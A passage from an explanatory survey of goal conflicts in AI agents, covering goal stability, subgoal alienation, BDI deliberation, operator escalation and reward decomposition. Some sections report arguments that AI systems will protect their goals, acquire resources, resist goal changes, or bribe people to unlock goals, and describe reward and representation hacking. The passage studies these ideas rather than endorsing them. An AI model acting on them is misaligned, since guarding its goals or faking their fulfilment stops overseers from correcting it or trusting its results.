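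Goertzel returned to the problem in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024). A metagoal is a goal about the system's own goals. One kind aims to keep the top-level goals stable, and another lets them change slowly. Goertzel doesn't think designers can simply lock the goals in place, because the system's adaptable parts will often find a way around the locked ones, and the system may also persuade or bribe someone to unlock them.

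His main tool for stability is the contraction mapping theorem. Let F be the change that one round of self-modification makes, and let d(x, y) measure how different two versions of the system are. Suppose there is a number c below 1 such that, for any two versions,

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y).

Each round then brings any two versions closer together, and repeated rounds lead to a single version that F leaves unchanged. Goertzel applies this to probability distributions over a system's possible states, but a single number can show how it works. Suppose the robot gives safety a weight of 0.9, and each round of self-modification multiplies the weight by 0.8 and adds 0.1. The weight falls to 0.82, then 0.756, then about 0.705, and settles at 0.5. A starting weight of 0.1 would rise to 0.5.

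So the theorem guarantees that the goals settle, but they may settle far from the goals the designers chose. In this example, the final weight doesn't depend on the starting weight. Designers who want the weight to stay at 0.9 must ensure that self-modification leaves 0.9 unchanged, which is most of the original problem.

Goertzel also uses Schauder's theorem for slow change. It guarantees that some version stays unchanged, even if versions don't get closer together, but gives no method of finding that version, so the system would have to search for an approximate answer. Goertzel argues that a system relying on such searches would have a reason to stay simple enough to understand itself. He admits that the system's possible states may not meet the theorem's conditions and that the search may take a lot of computation.

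He suggests that real systems might combine metagoals and become more willing to change a goal after failing to achieve it for a long time. That would keep a system from pursuing an impossible goal forever, but it would also make the most demanding goals the most likely to be changed. A robot that kept having near misses on a crowded street might lower its safety standard instead of finding a safer route.

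### Subgoals that outlive their source

Wang designed NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System) on the assumption that an intelligent system never has enough knowledge, time or memory. His chapter *The self-organization of goals* distinguishes the original goals that people give the system from the goals it derives by combining an existing goal with a belief. If the robot has the goal of finishing the northern round and believes that charging at the depot will help, it derives the goal of charging there.

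Before acting on this goal, the robot updates the "desire-value" of charging at the depot, which measures how well the evidence supports the statement that charging there is desirable. Its other goals also affect this value, so a goal of avoiding traffic might lower it. Only events with a high desire-value become goals that the system actively pursues. This is meant to keep the robot from acting on one goal in a way that ruins a more important one. The system also gives each goal a priority, which determines how much time it gets, and removes goals whose priority falls too low.

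When the company ends the round, the robot may go on visiting the depot, because NARS treats a derived goal as independent of its parent. The charging goal fades only if it loses priority or experience lowers its desire-value. Wang contrasts this with an ordinary subroutine, which stops when the program that called it stops. He argues that remembering and checking where every goal came from would take too many resources, and that a goal whose parent has ended may still serve other goals or become useful again. For example, if the northern round returned in spring, the robot could already have the goal of charging at the depot.

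Wang considers goal alienation inevitable in any truly intelligent system. A designer could allow only subgoals that provably fit the original goals, but Wang thinks the resulting system would be no more intelligent than a conventional computer. He also points out that alienation has produced much that people admire, such as art, games and the work of scientists who love science for its own sake.

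His argument about resources shows that a system can't keep a complete record of where its subgoals came from, but a partial record might provide most of the benefit. A robot could discard the origins of a thousand trivial subgoals and still keep a record of why it drives across town every day. Yudkowsky's proposal to recheck the chain before major actions is a compromise of this kind.

Having many goals offers some protection against a bad one. Wang (2012), in *Motivation Management in AGI Systems*, responds to Steve Omohundro's argument that AI systems with almost any goals will try to protect themselves and acquire resources. Wang agrees that they probably will, but thinks other goals can restrain these drives. He would try to stop such drives from becoming dominant rather than from forming. However, he accepts that a system's dominant goals may not be its original ones. The goals that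 restrain a dangerous drive can also lose priority, and NARS does not permanently protect the original goals.

### Can initial goals bind an adaptive system?

Wang debated this with Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, the non-profit that had published Yudkowsky's design. In the *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (April 2012), Wang argued that a system's goals change with its experience, so its designers can't fully control them unless they also control everything it experiences. Even fixed goals wouldn't guarantee safety, he added, because a system might cause harm through ignorance in a new situation. He expected safety to come mainly from education, and compared designing a safe AI to requiring parents to have only babies who will never become criminals.

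Muehlhauser agreed that subgoals would adapt but expected advanced systems to protect their final goals. He relied on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that a system is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. Muehlhauser accepted that a system's behaviour also depends on its knowledge and resources, but thought that the more it had of both, the more confidently people could expect it to achieve its final goals. For example, if a superintelligent machine's only final goal were to finish *Super Mario Bros.* within half an hour, he would be fairly confident that it would succeed.

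The two never agreed, and much of their disagreement depends on whether the system can tell its final goals from its subgoals. Yudkowsky's AI could, because each subgoal's value depends on its parent goal, but a system like NARS has no complete record of how its goals were derived. Bostrom's argument implies that a system has a reason to protect whatever final goals it currently has. If a subgoal has lost its parent goal and become an end in itself, the system has as much reason to protect it as the goals its designers chose. The argument therefore supports Muehlhauser only if the original goals survive until the system is able to defend them.

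In the post *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky expected that an AI built without deep understanding would by default improve itself haphazardly, and that its values might drift in the process. Once it became capable enough to guarantee that further changes preserved its values, they would freeze permanently. On this view, Wang could be right about an AI's early development and Muehlhauser about what follows.

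### Four ways that learning changes goals

Herd, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, distinguish four ways in which an agent's goals can change in practice:

- **Motivation drift:** the agent comes to value new things, as people do when they learn to like mushrooms.
- **Representation drift:** the agent's goals stay the same but its understanding of the world changes. Someone who decides that cows are pets may start protecting cows.
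- **Motivation hacking:** the agent deliberately edits its goals to make them easier to achieve.
- **Representation hacking:** the agent deliberately makes its goals look fulfilled when they aren't. An agent that values rabbits might simulate them instead of looking after real ones.

Subgoal alienation, in which a subgoal becomes a goal in itself, is a form of motivation drift. In people, things that predict a reward become rewarding themselves, which is how someone can come to want money for its own sake. A designer could prevent this by hard-wiring the goals and recalculating the value of everything else each time, much as Yudkowsky proposed. But hard-wiring makes representation drift, a change in how the agent represents the world, more dangerous. An agent with the fixed goal of making diamonds might misapply its definition of a diamond once it learned about quarks.

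Herd and colleagues suggest that alienation helps protect people from this problem. A Christian who loses their faith may still help the poor, because helping has become worthwhile in itself. The same mechanism that keeps a robot visiting a useless charger might also keep it careful around pedestrians after it has revised its original reasons for being careful.

Hacking calls for a different defence, which is to have the agent judge the predicted result of each option by its current goals. An agent that maximizes its total future reward would accept an implant that gives permanent bliss with no physical side effects. An agent that judges the result by its current goals would refuse the implant, because those goals would go unmet. However, predicting the result of every option takes far more computation than relying on learned values, so Herd and colleagues suggest a hybrid agent that uses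 learned values to guide its thoughts and full predictions to choose its actions. To prevent representation hacking as well, the designer must define the goals so that no simulation can satisfy them.

They conclude that each approach reduces some risks and increases others:

| Risk | Human-like goals that spread by association | Hard-wired goals |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation drift | High | None |
| Representation drift | Much lower | Possibly catastrophic |
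| Motivation and representation hacking | High | Lower |

### Little evidence from working systems

Researchers have tested very little of this. Yudkowsky's design was for an AI that nobody had built, and he admits that he made up the probabilities in one of his examples. Herd and colleagues offer arguments and analogies with people, but no experiments. Wang's group had built most of NARS by 2018 and was still testing it, but his chapter argues that alienation is inevitable and doesn't measure how often it happens.

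Goertzel has built the most, including the systems Webmind, Novamente and OpenCog. All three had practical uses, and he and his colleagues ran many experiments on them, though he says the experiments aimed more at understanding AGI than at impressive results. OpenCog's developers marked the scheme of wages and rent as implemented, which shows that they wrote the software but not that it keeps subgoals aligned. Goertzel's 2024 paper only sketches its proofs and leaves experiments on metagoals for later.

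In a 2002 mailing-list exchange titled *Re: supergoal stability*, one participant predicted that the real study of how goal systems behave would have to wait for AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees. Researchers could run a simple test of alienation sooner. They would give a system a goal, let it derive a subgoal, withdraw the original goal and record how much effort the system still spends on the subgoal. Repeating the test with and without links from subgoals to their parent goals would show how much alienation the links prevent and how much computing time they add.

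## How do agents detect and settle conflicts while they run?

Some conflicts appear only after a system has started work. A delivery robot's goals may become incompatible during the day because a street has closed or a sensor has failed. Such conflicts are easiest to detect in agents that store their goals as symbolic statements, such as *at(depot, robot)*, because a program can check whether two statements can both be true.

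### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Many of these agents follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) describes beliefs as the agent's information about the world, desires as the goals it may pursue, and intentions as the plans it has committed to. A filter selects which desires become intentions, for instance by checking that they are feasible. A reconsideration policy sets how often the agent reviews its intentions. Frequent review makes the agent more responsive but less stable.

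Agents also differ in when they give up an intention. A blindly committed agent keeps it until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives up if it believes success is impossible, and an open-minded agent gives up if it no longer has the goal that the intention served. An open-minded robot would stop driving to the northern depot once the northern round had ended. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) credits such rules with preventing both goal drift and endless deliberation. It adds that a task list in a language-model agent doesn't serve the same purpose unless the software records why each commitment still applies and what would end it.

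None of this determines which of two conflicting goals an agent should pursue. In *A Goal Deliberation Strategy for BDI Agent Systems*, Pokahr, Braubach and Lamersdorf point out that BDI systems were generally built on the assumption that an agent's goals were consistent, and programmers had to ensure that they were. They added a general mechanism for choosing between goals to Jadex, a software system for BDI agents, and illustrated it with a cleaning robot. The robot looks for waste and takes it to a bin during the day, patrols at night, and must always keep its battery charged.

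The programmer declares a *cardinality* to limit how many goals of one type can be active at once. For example, the robot may pursue only one piece of waste at a time. The programmer also declares *inhibition links*, each of which makes one goal block another. Charging blocks all other goals, cleaning up known waste blocks looking for more, and cleaning up a nearer piece blocks cleaning up a farther one. The links must never form a loop, which rules out the kind of cycle that majority voting among modules can produce.

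A waiting goal, which Pokahr and colleagues call an option, can become active if it passes two tests:

- No active goal inhibits it.
- The number of active goals of the same type is below the limit, not counting any that the new goal inhibits.

When a goal becomes active, every active goal that it inhibits becomes an option again. For example, if the robot is looking for waste and spots a can 5 metres away, cleaning up the can becomes active and looking for waste becomes an option. On the way, the robot spots a bottle 2 metres away, which is nearer than the can. Cleaning up the bottle inhibits cleaning up the can, so the can doesn't count towards the limit of one, and the robot goes for the bottle first. If the battery then runs low, charging replaces cleaning up the bottle. Whenever an active goal ends, the agent rechecks the goals that it was blocking, so the robot returns to the nearest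 piece of waste after charging.

Jadex reserves the word "suspended" for a different case, in which a goal's own conditions no longer hold. For example, the robot's goal of looking for waste is suspended at night, whatever other goals it has. This lets the agent distinguish a suspended goal, which can't resume until its conditions hold again, from an option, which can resume once the goal blocking it ends.

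Pokahr and colleagues tested how long these decisions take. In an artificial test where every goal competed with every other, decision time grew with the square of the number of goals. With more than 100 goals, the agent spent 90% of its time deciding what to pursue, though even 500 goals took less than a tenth of a second. The cleaning robot started with 100 pieces of waste and never spent more than 14% of its time deciding, because driving took much longer. These tests show that the method is fast enough, but they don't compare its choices with those of any other method.

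The method has limits, most of which Pokahr and colleagues acknowledge. It compares goals only in pairs, so a programmer can't specify that two goals together matter more than a third. It also doesn't take plans into account, so it won't detect that two apparently compatible goals both need the robot's only arm. And it detects only conflicts the programmer declared. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) suggests that a learned model could find undeclared conflicts by measuring how close desires are in a numerical representation, but this is mostly a proposal for future research.

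The agent in *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) uses an even simpler rule. It keeps its goals in a stack and always pursues the one on top. A new goal goes on top, and the old one waits until the new one is finished. This keeps the agent from switching back and forth between goals, but a trivial new goal can interrupt an important old one. Inhibition links avoid that problem because the programmer decides which goal takes precedence.

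Both methods settle a conflict by making one goal wait, so the robot still loses an hour of cleaning for every hour it charges. *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (2023) proposes a compromise. Its example is a system with one feature for landing safely and another for planning deliveries. When the two clash, the system temporarily relaxes one or both requirements, by no more than necessary, instead of switching one feature off. This works only for soft conflicts, in which a goal can be partly met.

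### Conflicts between a robot's goals and its parts

A robot can also have requirements that nobody has written down as goals. In *Using Logic to Handle Conflicts between System, Component, and Infrastructure Goals*, Schermerhorn and Scheutz distinguish three sources of goals. Agent goals include the operator's orders. Infrastructure goals keep the robot's software running, for example by restarting a program that has crashed. Component goals are the conditions that each part needs to work, such as enough light for a camera.

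One example is a security robot that detects an intruder and turns on its siren. The operator tells it to listen for the intruder's footsteps, but the robot can't hear anything over the siren. The robot's speech comes from a computer in the control room, so the operator can't hear the siren and may conclude that the detection was a false alarm. If the listening component had a stated requirement that the speakers be off, the robot could detect the conflict and report it.

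Schermerhorn and Scheutz tested the idea on a real robot in a dark hallway. The operator told it to go to the end, keep its lights off at all times, and try to report any wounded people. The robot used an infrared camera to find a wounded person in the first room. The experimenter then sabotaged that camera, and the infrastructure replaced it with an ordinary one, which needed light in the second room. The robot's goal manager found that turning on a light contradicted the order to keep the lights off, and the robot asked what to do. The operator cancelled the order, and the robot turned on its light and searched the room.

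The orders were compatible when the operator gave them and conflicted only because the camera broke. The robot needed a record of what each component required, because the list of orders alone wouldn't have revealed the problem. Schermerhorn and Scheutz describe a single run, and they added these records only to the components that the demonstration needed. The robot detected the conflict and asked the operator to settle it. Under the robot's rules, finding wounded people was a "soft" goal that had to give way to firm orders, so the robot could have skipped the room. Asking gave the operator a chance to decide that the search mattered more than the darkness.

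An agent also has to decide when to ask its operator about a conflict. The robot could have asked as soon as the infrared camera failed and got an answer while it was still driving down the hallway. But if there had been no more rooms to search, it would have interrupted a busy operator unnecessarily. In the demonstration, the robot monitored the light level but waited to ask until it needed the camera. If a component is rarely used or takes a lot of resources to monitor, Schermerhorn and Scheutz suggest checking it only when it is needed.

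*Harness as an Asset*, a 2026 paper on controlling AI agents, proposes that when a set of constraints has no solution, the system should find the smallest group of constraints that can't all hold. The system then offers a person a menu of ways to resolve the conflict, rather than asking an open question. Each option lists which constraint to relax, by how much, and what would follow. The system then records who approved the change and when.

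### Choosing what to do with a goal in MIDCA

The Metacognitive Integrated Dual-Cycle Architecture (MIDCA) lets an agent manage its own goals, which is useful when an operator is out of reach. In one cycle, the agent perceives the world, plans and acts. In a second, it monitors the first cycle and can change its planning method or its goals if something goes wrong.

Kondrakunta, Gogineni and Cox (2022) list six operations on goals in *Agent Goal Management Using Goal Operations*: selecting a goal to pursue, changing one into a similar goal, formulating a new one, monitoring whether one is still relevant, delegating one to another agent, and achieving one. For instance, a builder who runs short of mortar might change the goal from a sturdy tower to a wobbly one. Kondrakunta and colleagues studied what an agent should do when several operations are possible at once.

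Their agent first checks whether an unexpected event seriously affects its goals or its own condition, or is likely to recur often. It also estimates whether it has the resources to achieve more than 85% of its goals. It then applies rules in order:

1. If the event has a serious effect and resources are sufficient, formulate a new goal to deal with it.
2. If the effects are minor and resources are sufficient, choose between selecting another goal and changing the current one. Goals that respond to a crisis come first, then goals that preserve the agent or its resources, then ordinary tasks.
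3. If both choices lead to the same type of goal, take the one that uses fewer resources.

In one simulated test, an underwater vehicle searches 25 areas of sea off the coast of Georgia for concentrations of fish. When remoras (fish that cling to larger animals) attach to the vehicle, they slow it down and damage its paint, so it sets itself the goal of gliding backwards to shake them off, then returns to its survey. When it first meets a blocked route, it surveys a different area instead of stopping to investigate. That choice seems inconsistent with another of the agent's rules, under which it treats any new kind of event as a high risk to its goals.

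Kondrakunta and colleagues ran 300 trials of the survey and, for each type of agent, 2,000 trials in a simulated building site where an arsonist burned towers and a thief stole blocks. In both settings, an agent that ignored unexpected events achieved the smallest share of its original goals by the deadline. An agent that chose operations at random did better at first but wasted resources on poor choices. The agent with the rules gradually caught up with an agent in a world where nothing went wrong.

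The rules did much better than ignoring problems or choosing at random, but both of those are easy to beat. The tests don't show whether ranking crisis, preservation and ordinary goals caused the improvement, or whether a simpler rule such as "always deal with the problem first" would have done as well. Experts also set many of the thresholds by hand, so someone would have to set them again for a new kind of work.

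### Conflicts that nobody anticipated

All these systems depend on people to anticipate which goals inhibit each other, what a camera needs or how serious an event must be. In *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, Jones, Wray and Laird (2026) argue that training or rule design alone can't eliminate all conflicts. Their "constraints" include laws, orders and social norms as well as goals. In the earlier *Computational-level Analysis of Constraint Compliance for General Intelligence*, Wray, Jones and Laird (2023) called systems of constraints "messy" because individual constraints are often vague and it may be unclear which ones apply.

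The 2026 paper divides conflicts into three families. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Family | Type | Cause | Delivery robot example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfiability | Infeasibility | Two constraints directly contradict each other | One rule says to keep left and another says to keep right |
| | Incommensurability | The constraints have no common unit | Punctuality against the privacy of people on camera |
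| Mutual exclusivity | Resource contention | There is too little time, space or another resource | Two parcels are due at nine on opposite sides of town |
| | Causal preclusion | Satisfying one constraint makes another impossible | Sounding a horn to warn a cyclist breaks a rule about silence |
| Uncertainty | Epistemic | The agent lacks knowledge | The shape ahead could be a bag or a child |
| | Probabilistic | Chance affects the outcome | The robot may skid on ice |

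Designers can often deal with the first family before the system starts work, for example by ranking rules. The other two depend on the situation, and Jones and colleagues argue that nobody can foresee every combination of constraints and circumstances. The robot in the dark hallway fits this argument because each order was reasonable and the conflict came from a broken camera.

The argument shows that designers can't prepare a specific answer to every conflict, but a trained system may still handle new conflicts well, since training may teach general skills that carry over to cases nobody foresaw. Jones and colleagues allow for this. They specify what an agent must know and be able to do, but not whether that knowledge should take the form of explicit rules or a neural network.

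They propose a five-step process:

1. Recognize that the conflict is new, before acting on existing habits.
2. Work out what type of conflict it is.
3. Look for information that might bear on it, including information that the agent would normally ignore.
4. Propose several courses of action, evaluate them and choose one.
5. Carry out the choice and check whether it resolves the conflict.

The second step determines what could help in the later ones. More fuel may solve a resource conflict but won't resolve two contradictory orders. Jones and colleagues rated ten earlier approaches against seven kinds of knowledge that the process needs. None fully met the requirements to recognize the structure of a conflict or to judge whether a response would resolve it. Simpkins and Isbell's learned arbitrator expressed complex preferences well but had no way to judge the quality of its information. Jones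 and colleagues consider work on agents that manage their own goals, which includes MIDCA, a promising starting point.

### A sailor overboard

Jones and colleagues simulated an autonomous ship to find out what knowledge an agent needs, using scenarios adapted from a Naval Postgraduate School report, *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020). In one, the ship has urgent orders to return to base and is 20 nautical miles from port when it discovers that a sailor fell overboard 5 to 15 miles back. It has enough fuel to go back about 10 miles and still reach port, so it can save the sailor and return safely only about half the time.

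A rescue ship can assign values to making a rescue and to returning to base, then keep searching as long as the expected benefit exceeds the expected loss. Jones and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of this approach, varying the relative values and the safety margin for fuel. Ships with a 95% safety margin made few rescues, however highly they valued them. Ships with smaller margins made more rescues but more often failed to return.

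The resulting curve has a "knee", beyond which a few more rescues come with many more failed returns. A policy at the knee looks like a sensible compromise. It is also less sensitive to the exact value of a rescue relative to a return, which helps because nobody is likely to know that value.

But a ship following this policy sometimes spots the sailor and then turns back. Jones and colleagues argue that this violates a recognized duty to complete a rescue once the person is in sight. They propose a policy under which the ship goes home if fuel runs low before it spots the sailor, but stays to complete the rescue if it has already spotted the sailor. This policy produces almost the same balance of rescues and returns as the first, so someone comparing only the totals could easily miss the difference.

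The ship loses few returns by keeping the duty, partly because of how Jones and colleagues designed the scenario. According to the technical appendix, a sailor in sight can always be rescued eventually. If rescues often failed after hours of trying, the ship might lose many more returns by staying. A designer could also make the ship stay by adding a large penalty to the utility function for abandoning a sailor in sight, so the result isn't an argument against utility functions in general. The original function failed because it counted rescues and returns but left out what the ship had seen.

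Jones and colleagues relied on earlier research about the duty to rescue rather than asking people what the ship should do. They considered their scenarios simple enough for the right answer to be clear. That is plausible for the abandoned sailor, but people might disagree about how much risk the ship should take to fulfill this duty, or whether a sailor in sight has a stronger claim than one still missing.

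### Four pirate attacks at once

In another scenario, the ship has a standing duty to stop pirate attacks, and pirates attack four merchant ships at the same time. The ship can reach only one before the attacks end. Ranking the rules, for example by putting stopping pirates before inspecting debris, doesn't help, because all four demands come from the same rule. The inhibition links in Jadex could settle the conflict only if a programmer had already chosen a way to compare the attacks, as with the distances to pieces of waste.

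Jones and colleagues compared three ways to choose which ship to protect from attack: the nearest, the one with the highest potential ransom, or the one with the highest result when its ransom is multiplied by the chance of stopping the attack. Suppose the nearest ship has a ransom of $1 million and a 90% chance of being saved, a second has $10 million and 5%, and a third has $4 million and 50%. The expected savings are $0.9 million, $0.5 million and $2 million, so the third method protects the third ship, which neither of the other methods would choose.

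Over 1,000 simulations, this method avoided the most ransom on average, as expected, since it used more information than the others and aimed directly at the quantity that Jones and colleagues measured. Counting injured crew members instead might have favoured a different ship. The scenario still shows that the agent needs some way to compare cases that fall under the same duty. Turning a duty into a calculation helps here, whereas the sailor scenario required turning a calculation into a duty. Jones and colleagues worked out which change was needed in both cases, and they haven't yet shown that an agent can do so by itself.

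The agent also needs current information. In one variation, command sends a memo saying that more merchant vessels now carry water cannons and can defend themselves. Two of the four vessels in the simulation have them. An agent that ignores the memo may protect a vessel that doesn't need help and leave a defenceless one to the pirates. The agent must also consider the source of its information, since a random social media post would be a poor reason to abandon a vessel.

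In the last scenario, the ship must choose between stopping a pirate attack and inspecting an unidentified object adrift in the shipping lane, which it may never find again if it leaves. A fixed ranking would send it after the pirates despite that risk. Jones and colleagues suggest that the ship launch a small drone to mark the object with a beacon, deal with the pirates, and come back later. They did not simulate this case, which differs from the others because the drone reduces the conflict itself, letting the ship stop the pirates without losing the object. To find that solution, the agent would have to infer that a drone meant for tracking lifeboats could also track debris.

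## What happens when an agent's reward is split into parts?

Most agents that learn from rewards have no list of goals that a program could check for contradictions. They receive one number at each step, and if that number mixes speed, safety and battery charge, nobody can tell from it when two of them conflict. Reward decomposition keeps the parts separate. The designer writes the reward as a sum,

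r = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ,

and the agent learns a separate set of Q-values for each part. The arbitrator that Russell and Zimdars proposed adds these up, and whether its choice is the best one depends on how the subagents learn.

### Counting on control

A Q-value covers everything that follows an action, so each subagent needs an assumption about who will choose the later actions. In Q-learning, a common training method, the subagent assumes that it will choose them itself. When action a takes the agent from state s to state s′, subagent j moves its estimate of Qⱼ(s, a) towards

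rⱼ + γ maxₐ′ Qⱼ(s′, a′).

Here γ, the discount factor, is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps when it comes one step later, and the maximum is the value of the next action the subagent rates highest. But the arbitrator chooses the next action and may pick a different one.

The robot at the kerb shows the size of the error. If each subagent counts on its favourite action, they expect 8 for speed, 6 for safety and 3 for battery, or 17 in total. The robot can only do one thing, though, and the better total is 14. In general,

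Σⱼ maxₐ Qⱼ(s, a) ≥ maxₐ Σⱼ Qⱼ(s, a).

The two sides are equal only when some action is best for every subagent. The gap between them, 3 here, is therefore one measure of how strongly the goals conflict in a given state, though its size depends on the units of the rewards.

Russell and Zimdars avoid the error with a method called Sarsa, in which every subagent learns from the action a′ that the arbitrator actually takes next:

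rⱼ + γ Qⱼ(s′, a′).

Because a′ is the same for all the subagents, these targets add up to r + γ Q(s′, a′), which is what a single agent with the whole reward would compute. This leads to a globally optimal policy, whereas Q-learning in each subagent leads to a worse one. The policy is optimal only in the sense that it maximizes the sum of rewards the designer wrote down. The goals conflict as much as before, but the agent's value estimates no longer include gains that it can't obtain together.

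### An agent that waits forever

The overestimate can make an agent wait forever. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that can reach one goal, reach another or wait. Reaching either goal ends the task, so it can't reach both. Suppose each goal has a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9. Each subagent values waiting at 0.9, because it expects to reach its own goal one step later. Waiting therefore scores 1.8 in total, while going to either goal scores 1. The agent keeps waiting because each wait leaves it in the same state.

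With rewards r₁ and r₂, waiting scores γ(r₁ + r₂), so the agent waits forever if

γ > max(r₁, r₂) / (r₁ + r₂).

The threshold is 0.5 for equal rewards and 0.75 for rewards of 3 and 1, so an agent with γ = 0.9 would wait even when one goal is three times as valuable as the other. Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor. It resembles the story of Buridan's ass, which starves because it can't choose between food and water. The donkey's options are tied, but here waiting has a strictly higher score, so breaking ties at random doesn't help.

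The trap disappears if the subagents predict what the arbitrator will do. Suppose the arbitrator breaks the tie in favour of the first goal. The first subagent still values waiting at 0.9, but the second values it at 0, because the agent will never reach the second goal. The total for waiting is then 0.9, which is less than 1, so the agent sets off at once. An agent that is already stuck also recovers. As long as the arbitrator keeps waiting, each full update multiplies both subagents' values for waiting by 0.9. The total falls from 1.8 to 1.62 after one update and to about 0.96 after six, at which point the agent picks a goal.

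Attractors can also arise when the agent could reach every goal in turn. In another example, three fruits lie two steps away to the north, east and west, and there is a wall to the south. Bumping into the wall delays every fruit by one step and scores 3γ², or 2.43 when γ is 0.9. Moving towards one fruit takes the agent away from the other two and scores γ + 2γ³, or about 2.36. The agent therefore bumps into the wall indefinitely, as it would for any γ between 0.5 and 1.

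Laroche and colleagues prove that either of two conditions rules out attractors. The first is that no action ever leaves a subagent worse off than a wasted turn would. This holds in some scheduling problems, where work on one job only delays the others. The second is that the agent can undo every move, no reward is negative, and the discount factor is at most 1/(number of actions − 1), which is one third for four directions of movement. Without attractors, the agent may still make poor choices, but it keeps making progress towards some goal.

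### Egocentric, agnostic and empathic planning

Laroche and colleagues compare three assumptions that subagents can make about later actions. The totals in the table are for waiting in the two-goal example.

| Planning | Who chooses later actions | Total for waiting | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | The subagent itself | 1.8 | Attractors |
| Agnostic | Chance, with all actions equally likely | 0.86 | Too much fear of danger |
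| Empathic | The arbitrator | 0.9 | May not settle if subagents see only part of the state |

Agnostic planning has no attractors, because the values of a random policy add up correctly, like those of any other fixed policy. However, it underestimates the agent by assuming that its later moves will be random. Suppose a delivery robot can enter a towpath where one move delivers a parcel for a reward of 5, one drops the robot into a canal for a reward of −10, and two lead back to the road for no reward. If the trip ends after that move and the discount factor is 0.9, agnostic planning gives entering the towpath a value of 0.9 × (5 − 10)/4, or about −1.1. An arbitrator that knows where the canal is would choose to deliver the parcel, so entering would be worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

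The methods were tested in Pac-Boy, a simplified Pac-Man. The agent moves through a maze with 76 positions, gets a reward of 1 for each fruit and loses 10 when one of two randomly moving ghosts touches it. Each fruit subagent observes only the agent's position and whether its own fruit is still there, so it has about 150 states to learn about, whereas the whole game has about 10²⁸.

With egocentric planning and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent went straight to the centre of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. Egocentric planning was nearly optimal with a discount factor of 0.4. With agnostic planning at 0.9, the agent rarely collected all the fruit because it avoided even distant ghosts. Empathic planning at 0.9 was also nearly optimal, but tended to take about 20 more turns than egocentric planning at 0.4.

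Lowering the discount factor is therefore a simple remedy, but it makes the agent short-sighted. A delay of ten steps reduces a reward of 1 to about 0.35 when γ is 0.9 and to about 0.0001 when γ is 0.4. This does little harm in Pac-Boy, where heading for the nearest fruit is a good strategy. But when Laroche and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, the short-sighted agent could no longer detect distant fruit. The empathic agent did better, even with noise that had ten times the standard deviation.

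Empathic planning provably reaches the best policy if every subagent sees the whole state. In Pac-Boy, each subagent sees only part of it, and one that can't see the ghosts can't predict when the arbitrator will flee. Learning always converged in these experiments, but the guarantee doesn't hold when subagents see only part of the state, which is also when splitting the reward saves the most work.

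### Ghosts against pellets

Splitting a reward can greatly reduce the number of states an agent has to learn about. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent for the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man with a separate value estimate for every pellet, fruit and ghost. The game has about 10⁷⁷ possible states, but each part has only about a thousand, few enough to store in a table. The agent scored well above people and earlier AI systems, whether games began from the usual position or from random points in a person's game.

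| | Usual start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier AI score | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Hybrid Reward Architecture | 25,304 | 23,770 |

The agent's designers helped it by extracting the position of every object from the screen and setting the weight of each type of object by hand. The positions alone don't explain the result. When van Seijen and colleagues gave them to a standard learning method called A3C, its score from the usual start rose only from 2,168 to 2,423. In a simpler fruit-collecting task, the split agent still did clearly better than an ordinary one, even though both used the same network and the split agent had no further knowledge of the task. A version for Ms. Pac-Man that memorized successful sequences of moves reached the maximum score of 999,990, but only because the game repeats itself exactly from the usual start.

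The agent used agnostic planning, and its goals came into conflict. Touching a ghost counted as −1,000 and eating a pellet as 10. An early version's score rose to about 10,000 points and then fell as it learned more, because it had trouble finishing levels. When only a few pellets remained, the expected penalty from ghosts outweighed the reward from the pellets. For example, if heading for the last pellet raises the chance that a random walk will meet a ghost by two percentage points, the expected penalty grows by 20, twice what the pellet is worth.

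Van Seijen and colleagues solved this by rescaling the combined value of everything that scores points to between 0 and 1, and reducing the weight on ghosts to −10. The last pellet could then count for as much as a full board had. MO-GRPO rescales a language model's rewards in a similar way, with a similar side effect. The relative weight of points and danger now changes during the game, so the agent no longer maximizes a fixed sum of rewards.

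### Rewards on different scales

The Ms. Pac-Man agent's designers could adjust the weight on ghosts because they had built all the parts. Simpkins and Isbell tested what happens when different programmers write the parts. They multiplied the rewards in their simulated rabbit's wolf-avoiding module by 10, as a different programmer might have done, and retrained the rabbit. The agent that added up Q-values then settled at a clearly lower score.

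Its modules learned by Sarsa, which avoids the kind of overestimate that causes attractors and finds the best policy for the sum of the rewards. Its score fell because multiplying one of the rewards by 10 changes which policy is best. Simpkins and Isbell's own arbitrator never adds up Q-values, so its score didn't fall. However, it may need the full state of the world as input. In the rabbit's 5 × 5 grid, that means 15,625 states instead of the 625 that each module has to learn.

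A recent alternative lets the parts compete for control. Shabadi and Mallik (2026), in *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, give each goal its own policy, which proposes an action and a bid. The highest bidder controls the agent for the next few steps. Bidding reduces a policy's reward, because otherwise every policy would learn to bid too much. Each policy therefore bids according to its control gain, the difference between its expected reward if it wins and if it loses. At the kerb, the control gain is 8 − 5 = 3 for the speed subagent and 6 − 2 = 4 for the safety subagent, so safety should win and the robot should wait.

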